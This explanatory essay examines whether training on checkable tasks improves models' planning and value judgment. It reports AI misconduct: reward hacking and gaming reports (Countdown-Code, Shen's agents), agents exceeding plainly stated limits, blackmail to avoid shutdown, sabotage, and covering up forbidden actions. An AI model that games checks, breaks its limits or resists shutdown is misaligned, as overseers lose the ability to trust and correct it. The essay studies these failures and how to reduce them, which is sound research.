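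Researchers would give the original model and all the copies the same dilemmas in the same words, since guidance in a prompt can also change an answer. They would test each model with thinking on and off. If RLVR mainly makes reasoning traces more useful, the gain should appear mostly with thinking on. If it also changes a model's immediate leanings, verdicts should also differ between models with thinking off.

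This design gets much more information out of each model because every dilemma provides a data point, whereas correlating scores across models yields only one data point per model. If the difference between two copies' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across 500 dilemmas, the standard error of the average difference would be 15/√500, or about 0.67 points, so a gain of 2 points would be unlikely to come from the choice of dilemmas. The researchers would still have to repeat the training and use several model families, because the same training can help one model and hurt another.

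Philosophers could grade the reasoning in answers of similar length without knowing which copy wrote each one. Researchers could test the verdicts without knowing the right answer. They could ask whether the town may build the flood wall, once as a question from the town and once as a question from the village, with identical facts. A model that says yes to the town and no to the village is siding with whoever asks. If RLVR made such reversals rarer, people in the town and the village could both consider that an improvement, even if they still disagreed about the wall.

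## How do models handle open-ended planning and strategy?

The dilemmas in those studies already specified who was involved and what the options were. A council has to work out for itself what the problem is, think of plans and predict their effects before it can weigh the town's claim against the village's.

### From calculation to dilemma

David Jonassen, who co-wrote the 2003 paper on Hong's astronomy simulation, sorted problems into 11 types in 2000. He later placed ten of them on a scale from well structured to ill structured, leaving out logic puzzles. The table gives a flood wall example of each.

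| Structure | Type | Flood wall version |
|---|---|---|
| Well structured | Algorithmic | Convert the river's flow from cubic feet to cubic metres |
| | Story problem | Calculate from a written account when the water will reach the village |
| | Rule-using | Search a database for every past flood on the river |
| Intermediate | Decision-making | Choose among three contractors and justify the choice |
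| | Troubleshooting | Find out why a pump has failed |
| | Diagnosis-solution | Find out why a street keeps flooding and recommend a remedy |
| Ill structured | Strategic performance | Direct an evacuation while the water is rising |
| | Case analysis | Study the whole dispute and argue for a policy |
| | Design | Draw up a scheme of flood defences |
| | Dilemma | Decide whether the town may protect itself at the village's expense |

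*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) used these types to compare how people and models reason. The study collected about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. The transcripts came from 236 people working on 30 problems that needed no expertise, such as what to do about a friend who takes two days to answer texts. Fifteen of the models solved the same 30 problems. A language model then marked each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting a goal, breaking a problem into parts or checking a step.

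The evidence is thinnest for ill-structured problems. Only 539 of the 10,597 text problems were ill structured, and none involved strategic performance, which requires acting as a situation changes. Most of the dilemmas came from disputed claims about medicine or world politics that the researchers had turned into questions. When a problem had no right answer, a judge model compared each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "accuracy" on a dilemma is based on the judge model's comparison rather than a correct answer.

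### Starting on the solution too soon

Models tended to start solving a problem before they had described it. They most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts, doing so in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis-solution problems. The pattern most closely associated with success began with identifying the relevant features and constraints. For example, a model with the more common habit might start calculating how high the wall must be before identifying who lives downstream.

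That finding doesn't fully hold for the problems most like the flood wall. In case analysis, picking out relevant features was among the first three elements of the typical model trace, much as it was in the typical human one. Reasoning forward from the facts wasn't among the model trace's main elements.

It is also unclear whether describing the problem first is always better. The architect in Simon's example starts work with most of the requirements still unknown, and Dorst and Cross found that designers develop the problem and the solution together. A council may not learn that the village objects to a wall until someone has sketched one. An early sketch does harm mainly if nobody revises the description of the problem afterwards.

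### Checking where there is something to check

People and models also differed in how they kept track of their own reasoning. Li and colleagues scored each element from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusting for length. From story problems to case analysis, the score for checking individual steps fell by 0.76 in the models' traces and 0.16 in people's. The score for judging whether the overall reasoning was on track fell by 0.72 for models and 0.08 for people. As problems became less structured, people paid slightly more attention to their goals and to the limits of their own knowledge, while models paid less.

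Part of this contrast arises because the models started higher. Over all 30 problems, they checked their steps more than people did, with an average score of 0.67 against 0.41. If the diagnosis-solution problems fall midway between the other two kinds, the models' average fell from about 1.05 on story problems to 0.29 on case analysis, and people's fell from about 0.49 to 0.33. By that rough estimate, the models checked about as much as people did on case analysis, without the large amount of extra checking they had done on problems whose answers can be recomputed.

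The researchers think that models learned this habit from rewards for checkable answers. Their study didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm this, but the explanation is plausible. A model that has learned to check a sum by redoing it can't use that method to check a judgment about what the town owes the village. It could make other checks, such as asking whether the town would accept the same treatment from a neighbour upstream, but contest problems give no practice at those.

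Readers may also find it hard to notice when a model's reasoning has failed. People's unsuccessful attempts were much less coherent than their successful ones (1.02 against 1.81), but in models the gap was less than a quarter as large. A council could therefore read a coherent argument for the wall and see little sign that it was a bad one.

Comparing two of the models gives a direct look at transfer, because DeepScaleR-1.5B is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further RLVR training on mathematics. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

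| Problem type (number of problems) | Before the mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (6,061) | 46.2 | 49.6 |
| Story problem (304) | 57.9 | 65.1 |
| Case analysis (149) | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Design (153) | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Dilemma (237) | 16.5 | 17.3 |

The training helped with calculation and word problems. On each of the three ill-structured types, the score changed by one or two problems. Hu's group got similar results with a model of the same size. But the flat scores don't rule out some transfer, because a model this small may be so far behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it could improve a lot and still lose nearly every comparison.

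### Telling a model how to structure its reasoning

Li and colleagues next tried giving models the structure they seemed to lack. For each problem type, they identified the sequence of elements most associated with success and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into written instructions. The instructions for dilemmas, more than 1,200 words long, tell the model to identify the conflicting values, the people affected and the hard constraints. The model should then look for responses beyond an unnecessarily narrow set of choices, and finally check that its conclusion is consistent with its assumptions.

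With these instructions, the accuracy of the five strongest models rose by an average of 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems. Most of the gain came from dilemmas (18.8 points) and case analysis (8.4). Design rose by only 2.0, which is within the margin of error. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points across all problem types, probably because it is hard to follow a long plan while solving a problem, but their average on ill-structured problems hardly changed. Even the strongest models tested were openly available ones with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may gain less.

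The researchers conclude that capable models have abilities they don't use unless someone prompts them. The instructions support this to some extent, because they were the same for every dilemma and contained no facts about any particular one, so the model had to work out for itself who was affected and which values conflicted. Zhu and Lazar similarly found that models writing a rubric could list considerations that they then left out of their own answers. People do this too, as when Gick and Holyoak's participants used the story about the general only after a hint.

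But the hint can be a large part of the solution. Someone had already classified the problem as a dilemma and told the model to look for people who might be harmed and for less obvious options. A council that knew to give those instructions would already be close to asking about the village and the farmland upstream. The experiment shows that models can carry out these steps, but not that they can recognise when a problem calls for them.

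The grading may also have favoured the guided answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for problems without a right answer, so the instructions could have made responses more like the reference without making them wiser. A useful control would be an equally long prompt that asks for a thorough, well-organised answer but doesn't describe the steps. If dilemma scores rose just as much with that prompt, the specific steps would explain little of the improvement.

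Random variation in the judge's scores is a smaller worry. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) report that when the same judge graded the same outputs repeatedly on a test of complex instructions, scores moved by up to 2%, far less than the gain on dilemmas. In their other example, when they changed the prompt for a task that involved drawing diagrams, one model's score for logic rose from 67.7 to 80.6 while its overall score fell. Guidance on a dilemma could similarly make an answer more thorough but less decisive, and a single score wouldn't show both changes.

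### An exam for urban planners

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote an exam of 405 urban planning questions based on licensing exams and university courses, in a Chinese and an American version. They tested 25 models, most of them small and openly available. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged about 84%, and the weakest averaged 39%. Each level of the exam is named after a mental skill and has its own kind of question.

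| Level | Typical question | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6 |
| Understand | Pick every correct statement | 55.3 |
| Apply | Work through a planning scenario | 76.2 |
| Analyze | Say whether a claim about planning is right | 81.8 |
| Evaluate | Give the technical term for what the question describes | 37.9 |

Deng and colleagues infer that models analyse better than they understand, but differences in question format could produce the same pattern. A guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question, but rarely when a model must pick every correct statement, and almost never when it must supply a term. The paper also applies its labels inconsistently, using one true-or-false question about how towns develop as an example of "Analyze" in one place and "Apply" in another. An "Evaluate" question might ask for the name of the theory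 that a city grows around several centres, so the 37.9% is a score for vocabulary rather than value judgment.

Deng and colleagues' more relevant finding, from reading the models' answers, is a failure they call "wickedness paralysis", in which a model lists the considerations on every side and then declines to choose. Their example is a request for an exception to zoning rules that would allow affordable housing but change the character of a neighbourhood. Models typically mentioned housing supply, fairness, property rights and precedent, then recommended balancing everyone's interests. The researchers don't say how often this happened, and the sample answers they print deal with towns and medieval cities rather than conflicts of values.

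They blame training that rewards balanced, uncontroversial answers. If they are right, models are able to commit to an answer but have learned not to. Models can commit when a question demands it, as they did on Madur's moral scenarios. But producing a verdict is easy, since one can be picked at random. Chiu's group found that models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how their considerations led to their conclusion, so a model that only lists considerations may be omitting the step it does worst.

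Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking for a recommendation on the zoning request several times, varying the order of the considerations and whether the housing developer's letter comes before or after the neighbours'. If the model had a reasoned position and was only reluctant to state it, the recommendation should stay the same and follow from the reasons. If the recommendation changes with the order, the model probably had no position to withhold. Running the test on a base model and its later versions would also show which stage of training introduced the reluctance. Preference training is at least as likely a cause as RLVR.

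A model isn't always wrong to decline to recommend a plan. A city pays its planner to make recommendations and can dismiss the planner afterwards, but no one has given a model that authority, and Rittel and Webber distrusted experts who promote their own idea of the good. The council would learn nothing new from advice to balance all interests. It might be best served by a conditional answer, such as a recommendation to build the wall only if the village accepts compensation. This gives the council a specific claim to examine without implying that the facts have settled the matter.

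### Forecasts, which time can check

Much of a plan consists of predictions, which eventually become checkable. Anyone can score a forecast that a village has a 30% chance of flooding within five years, but they may have to wait five years to do it. Forecasts are therefore harder to check than contest problems but easier to check than value judgments.

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

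q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. With a true chance of 30%, saying 30% costs 0.21 on average and flatly predicting no flood costs 0.30. Unlike a reward for right answers only, this score favours a model that admits how uncertain it is.

On questions of this kind, AI has caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

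A separate tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus shows the same trend. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

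Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the first of these comparisons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, and the people who made them worked mostly alone and rarely updated them, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as those forecasts age. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prediction-market prices that come with some of the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices. The superforecasters hadn't either, so the objection is more a reason to doubt the test than evidence in the humans' favour. The Metaculus result, which doesn't depend on old human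 forecasts, also points to near-equality.

This success is weaker evidence of transfer from mathematics than it might seem, because the top systems also search for news, combine several models and sometimes include models trained for forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* describes training on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that narrowed the gap to superforecasters but didn't close it. This is still training on checkable tasks, since the outcomes eventually provide an answer key. Researchers could learn whether it improves judgment more widely by testing the same model before and after training on questions that no outcome will settle, such as how much weight to give the village's claim. Forecasting might transfer better than mathematics because a forecaster must decide which facts matter and stay open to being wrong, but it might also teach a model only to follow base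 rates and market prices.

The council's questions are harder to score than most ForecastBench questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether good calibration (events given a 30% chance happening about 30% of the time) extends to vaguer questions about the distant future. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. These predict what will happen if something else happens, and any plan depends on them. If the council builds the wall, it can check the forecast of how often the village floods with a wall, but not the forecast for the village without one.

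A model trained on past cases can still misjudge what an action would cause. Suppose towns build flood walls mostly on rivers where flooding is already getting worse. Villages downstream of walls will then flood more often than other villages, even if the walls add little to the flooding. A model that had learned this pattern from thousands of resolved questions would earn a good Brier score for forecasting those floods, but it would mislead a council that wanted to know how much a new wall would increase flooding downstream.

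### Good forecasts and good bets

Strategy also requires acting on forecasts, which even a good forecaster can do badly. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested both forecasting and acting. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI searched for information, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual $100 bet. After the match, each model received the score and wrote a reflection. The results could not have appeared in the models' training data, because every match took place after their training ended.

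The bet also tests whether a model can weigh its forecast against the odds. Suppose a bookmaker pays back $300 on a winning $100 bet. If a team's chance of winning is 40%, the bet returns $120 on average, a profit of $20. At 30%, it loses $10 on average. A model can estimate the chance perfectly and still lose money by backing the likelier winner whatever the odds. Ding and colleagues found that the models differed in the quality of their decisions and in how accurately they assessed their own abilities, even where their predictions didn't differ.

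Betting on the World Cup is still much simpler than the council's situation, because a bet has no effect on the match. If the council offers the village compensation, the village may refuse, go to court or propose a better plan, and the council must then respond. Cooperation games test this kind of interaction more directly, because the players' choices affect each other. The betting task also gave the models a goal, and they could all count their winnings in the same currency.

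### When better forecasts can settle an argument about values

A council has to choose its goal as well as pursue it, and a small calculation shows how far forecasting can help. Suppose that over the next 20 years the wall would cut the town's chance of a serious flood from 40% to 5% and raise the village's from 10% to 30%. Let w be how bad a flood in the village is compared with one in the town. If the council simply wants the least expected harm, ignoring the cost of the wall, it should build when

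35 > 20w, that is, when w is less than 1.75.

A perfect forecaster could supply the 35 and the 20, but not the value of w. A shopkeeper who counts the two floods equally will want the wall. A villager who sets w at 3, because poor households recover more slowly and never agreed to the risk, will oppose it. Part of that difference is factual, since someone can measure how slowly households recover, but how much the lack of consent should count is not a factual question.

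Better forecasts could still end the dispute. If engineers found that the wall would raise the village's risk by only 10 points, the threshold would move to 3.5, and both should accept the wall without changing their values. A model could therefore make real progress on a disagreement about values just by finding a design with that effect. This works only if everyone's w falls on the same side of the new threshold. It doesn't work for a villager who thinks a town may never knowingly flood its neighbours, because no number for w describes her view. She would need a plan that sends no extra water to the village.

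## Does this training also change what a model is disposed to do?

A test of moral argument may not measure a model's conduct at all, as when the council's agent leaves the downstream forecast out of its planning application. A model's abilities limit its conduct, but training can improve those abilities while making its conduct worse.

### When the check rewards cheating

RLVR also reinforces improper methods if the check doesn't detect them. Suppose an agent prepares the same application 16 times for a simulated planning office. Eight files include the downstream forecast, and the office approves four of them. The other eight omit it, and the office approves six. Under DeepSeek's scoring rule, each approved file scores about +0.77 and each rejected one −1.29, so the files with the forecast average −0.26 and those without it +0.26. Training therefore makes the omission more common, even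 though the reward isn't based on the forecast and half of the honest files received the full reward.

This is reward hacking again, but with an exact check instead of a reward model. The check correctly records whether the office approved the file, but it doesn't measure how the agent got the approval.

RLVR can amplify even a small amount of cheating that a model has already learned. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model earned its reward when a set of tests passed, and the researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right. Before RLVR, the model had learned to imitate example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. During RLVR, it cheated more and more, until its test score was rising while the number of correct solutions collapsed. This fits the evidence that RLVR often works by making a model's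 existing methods more frequent. The result also means that a model can pick up cheating by imitating another model's solutions.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) separated ability from conduct more cleanly. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as an agent that completes computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. In the restricted version, the instructions limited the number of requests. The agent could always reach the basic goal within the limit, but it could complete more jobs and earn more reward by exceeding it. Shen compared training that rewarded only the amount of work done with training that also subtracted 1 from the reward for any violation. The table gives results from 48 attempts per version.

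| Measure | Before training | Reward for work only | Reward minus a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work completed with full permission (1 = all) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Work completed under the limit (1 = all) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts that broke the limit and profited | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Attempts that met the goal with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |

Training that rewarded only the amount of work done made the agent better at its job, and it completed nearly everything when it had full permission. The same training also taught it to ignore a limit that its instructions stated plainly. The amount of work rose steadily, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

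In another of Shen's tasks, the agent had to repair software and publish a report on the repair, and the reward depended on the report. The reported score approached its maximum while the repairs got worse.

Shen designed these tasks so that cheating always earns a higher reward than the best honest attempt, which is probably less common in ordinary training. Mixing in tasks that didn't reward cheating helped only for a while. After equal amounts of training, the rate of violations that increased reward on the computing task was 18.8% when a quarter of the training tasks rewarded cheating, and 81.3% when all of them did. But with further training, the model trained on the quarter mixture reached 97.9%.

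The penalty works when it costs more than the cheating earns. If V_s is the highest reward available with a violation and V_c the highest without one, the honest optimum is better when

penalty > V_s − V_c.

In the planning example, the omission raises the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.75, so honesty would score higher if the penalty for the omission were above 0.25. If an auditor caught only one omission in five, the penalty would have to exceed 1.25. The auditor also needs a rule to apply. A program can check whether the file contains the forecast, but not whether the file treats the village fairly.

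### How far cheating spreads

A model might learn a narrow habit, such as "exceed this limit", or a general one, such as "do whatever raises the score". The general habit would affect many more tasks. Cheng's two-stage model is one reason to expect at least some spread to similar tasks.

The models in *Countdown-Code* went on to cheat on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems outside their training. Shen took a model trained on software reports and tested it on 25 tasks from an outside benchmark, including the games Wordle and Minesweeper. The benchmark flagged cheating in 32% of the original model's attempts and 68% of the trained model's. Shen picked the tasks as illustrations, so these rates don't describe the whole benchmark. Violations also appeared on some computing tasks that had shown none in 36 attempts before training, though 36 attempts could miss a rare habit by chance.

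Rule-following also carried over to new tasks. Shen gave a resource-allocation task to two agents trained only on software reports, one with the penalty and one without. The agent trained with the penalty profited from a violation in 27.4% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for the other. Shen then had another such pair, trained only on resource tasks, release a piece of work whose owner changed the approval rules midway. Both did all the work, but the agent trained with the penalty followed the rules throughout in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the other. Learning not to exceed a request limit apparently made the agent more careful about an out-of-date approval.

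In all of these tasks, an agent could raise its score by cheating, so they don't show whether an agent that cheats for points would also mislead a councillor in conversation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers should no longer treat reward hacking as a collection of separate bugs, because current models can reason about how developers evaluate them.

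Changing the instructions during training may limit the spread. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the bad behaviour while they train on it. The council's developers might tell the agent, "In this exercise, do whatever gets the file approved, even if you leave things out." The agent is then following an instruction when it leaves something out, so rewarding the omission is less likely to train it to omit things when nobody has asked.

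*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, sketches the mechanism mathematically. Training shifts the model's behaviour from what the prompt already produces to what the reward favours, and only part of that shift carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent normally omits the forecast from 10% of files and the rewards push this to 90%. Without the special instruction, training raises the rate by 80 points. If the instruction alone brings the rate to 85%, training adds only 5 points, and if half of that carries over, the omission rate on ordinary files rises by 2.5 points. The drawback is that useful skills learned under the special instruction may also carry over only in part.

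A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions worked only if their meaning matched the unwanted trait. It also found that something in a prompt may still trigger the trait. The experiments used imitation training, so they don't show whether the method works for reinforcement learning.

### Do reasoning models share less?

A model can also become less generous without cheating or breaking any other rule. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with economic games. In the public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players split it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends with 200 points, and if nobody does, each ends with 100. But a contributor gets back only 50 of the 100 points they put in,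 so each player does better by keeping their points, whatever the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to give the other 100 points, which are doubled when given. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times with four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025. Each pair in the table has a model without explicit reasoning and a reasoning counterpart.

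| Pair | Contributed to the pot (of 100) | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 49.6% → 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47.3% → 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 48.8% → 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41.0% → 32.1% |

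The reasoning versions gave less in every comparison, though the drop was small for Claude in the first two games. Results were mixed when the models could pay to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 games and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart.

When four copies of a model played ten rounds together, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by keeping its own points and taking a share of what they contributed. But it contributed more when playing with GPT-4o than with copies of itself, so its selfishness wasn't fixed. If the council and three other towns each sent an agent to negotiate over a shared reservoir, the most calculating agent might get its own town the best deal but make the reservoir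 less likely to be built.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because companies change more than one thing between models. Without any further training, GPT-4o's contributions also fell from 96% to 33% when Li and Shirado told it to work through 15 steps of reasoning before deciding. GPT-4o had generated the steps itself, and one sequence ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". Reasoning before answering can therefore be enough to reduce cooperation, at least if the model treats its own points as the goal.

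The prompts never stated a goal. A model could aim for the most points for itself or for the group, and the choice is a value judgment. If a model aims for its own points, keeping them is the single right answer. A model that has practised on thousands of problems with single right answers may be more inclined to interpret the game that way. Researchers could test this by telling the models to maximise the group's total. If o1 then contributed every time, its earlier low contributions would reflect the goal it had assumed, not an inability to work out what cooperation achieves.

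### Teaching a model why

Developers also train models on values directly, and the effects of this training can carry over to new situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

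| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also discusses its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

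The advice conversations resembled the tests much less than the other training material did. In these conversations, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model only recommends what to do, whereas in the tests the model acts as an agent and faces that temptation itself. Yet the advice worked as well as the best set of practice scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

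The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, while training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios.

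Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action. That is plausible, and it suggests a remedy for the experts' habit of leaving the general rule out of an argument. But the researchers changed other things along with the explanations. For the practice scenarios that worked best, they had Claude write its responses under instructions that called it "deeply opposed to deception", then removed the instructions before training. The responses may have worked because they expressed stronger values, whether or not they gave reasons. The advice also depended on careful editing. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why), misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. A large collection of ordinary advice might therefore have had very little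 effect.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, with a different starting point than the 22% in the table. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a lighter version of the audit, training on constitution documents and then example conversations improved every measure, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

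That later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the model would keep its values through a long run of RLVR with a check it can game. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tried a related combination on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, first training the model's character and then rewarding it on programming tasks where it could cheat. The character training did not prevent reward hacking, which the researchers measured on tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions.

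### Why values training can stay narrow

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models and has investigated incidents in which the models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The judgment draws on that experience, not on a measurement of how often training generalizes poorly.

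The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's group found that the obvious method, training on cases like the test, didn't carry over to the audit. They tried many sets of training material before finding one that worked this well, so their best result is better evidence of what is possible than of what usually happens. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct evidently depended on whether it was acting as Claude.

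Other results suggest that the effects of training spread more widely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best corrections carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, to audits in longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The conditions were favourable, because each fault already had public benchmarks and the agents could measure every attempt. A tendency to favour whichever town is paying for the advice might have no benchmark until somebody noticed it.

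It can also be hard to trace the source of a model's conduct. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined versions of Google's Gemini that would blackmail someone in the same kind of scenario, and traced the behaviour largely to an earlier model whose responses Gemini had learned to imitate. Removing some small sets of prompts from the training data didn't stop the blackmail, but having a different model write the responses to them did. Kutasov's group likewise concluded that the blackmail in Claude came mainly from gaps in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and not from the training that built its skills. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Without such measurements, a reasoning model's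 misbehaviour is weak evidence that RLVR caused it.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Both good and bad values can therefore spread from narrow training, though not reliably. But acquiring values is different from getting better at judgment. The instructions stated whether Shen's agent was allowed to exceed the limit, so it didn't have to work that out. It became less obedient and more productive, and neither change shows whether it would give better or worse advice about the village.

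The blackmail tests have a similar limitation. In one response from before the corrective training, the model wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", but chose to do it anyway because its assigned goal seemed more important. After training on advice, a model in the same scenario called the threat manipulative and accepted the shutdown. It may have become better at weighing the considerations, or it may have adopted the priorities in Anthropic's constitution. The test can't show which happened, because almost everyone agrees that the blackmail is wrong. The difference would matter in the flood wall case, where people disagree about the priorities themselves.

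Researchers could measure ability and conduct together by giving a model two tasks before and after RLVR. In the first, it would prepare the planning application under pressure to get it approved. In the second, given in a separate conversation, it would review a file from which another agent had left out the downstream forecast. If the trained model condemned the omission in the review but left the forecast out of its own file, its conduct would have failed while its judgment remained sound. If it had condemned the omission before training and defended it afterwards, its judgment would have changed too. The council could still use the first model to review other people's applications, but it would have reason to distrust the second even as an adviser.

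## Can value judgment be trained directly, and how would anyone check the result?

Developers can train a model directly on moral and open-ended questions, as Kutasov's group did with ethical advice, instead of waiting for mathematics practice to improve its value judgments. But reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and these questions have no answer key, so developers must first find another way to score the answers.

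### A rubric instead of an answer key

Medical advice can be good or bad in several ways at once, so a program can't grade it by comparing two numbers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each medical question its own rubric. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150.

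A language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes a rubric, typically with seven or eight criteria. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then answers the question 16 times, and a judge model checks the answers against the rubric. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

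reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).

The rest of the training works like RLVR, which amounts to using a rubric with one criterion.

The researchers set the weights at 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, an answer would still earn about 0.45 if it applied the formula correctly, showed its working and used the patient's details, but recommended all 780 milliequivalents. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but the single mark doesn't show how it weighed the criteria.

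The method worked well on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. A model trained on a judge's overall marks, with no rubric, scored 23.9%. Training with model-written rubrics raised this to 35.9%, slightly more than training with the physicians' rubrics (34.8%). But the score reached only 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without a reference answer, which the flood wall question also lacks.

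The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the main medical tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. But rubric training on science questions also improved results on a multiple-choice test, where the score doesn't depend on a judge.

In another of the group's experiments, removing the importance labels from the rubrics did not hurt performance (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). This is probably because a good medical answer can meet nearly all the criteria at once, so their relative importance rarely matters. In the flood wall example, however, meeting one criterion can mean failing another. Only 1.9% of the medical training questions concerned ethics, so the results show little about such conflicts.

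Rubrics can also improve training where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right. But a person or model must apply the criteria, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even leading models make many errors when they check detailed ones. A majority vote over several checks helped, though each extra check helped less than the one before.

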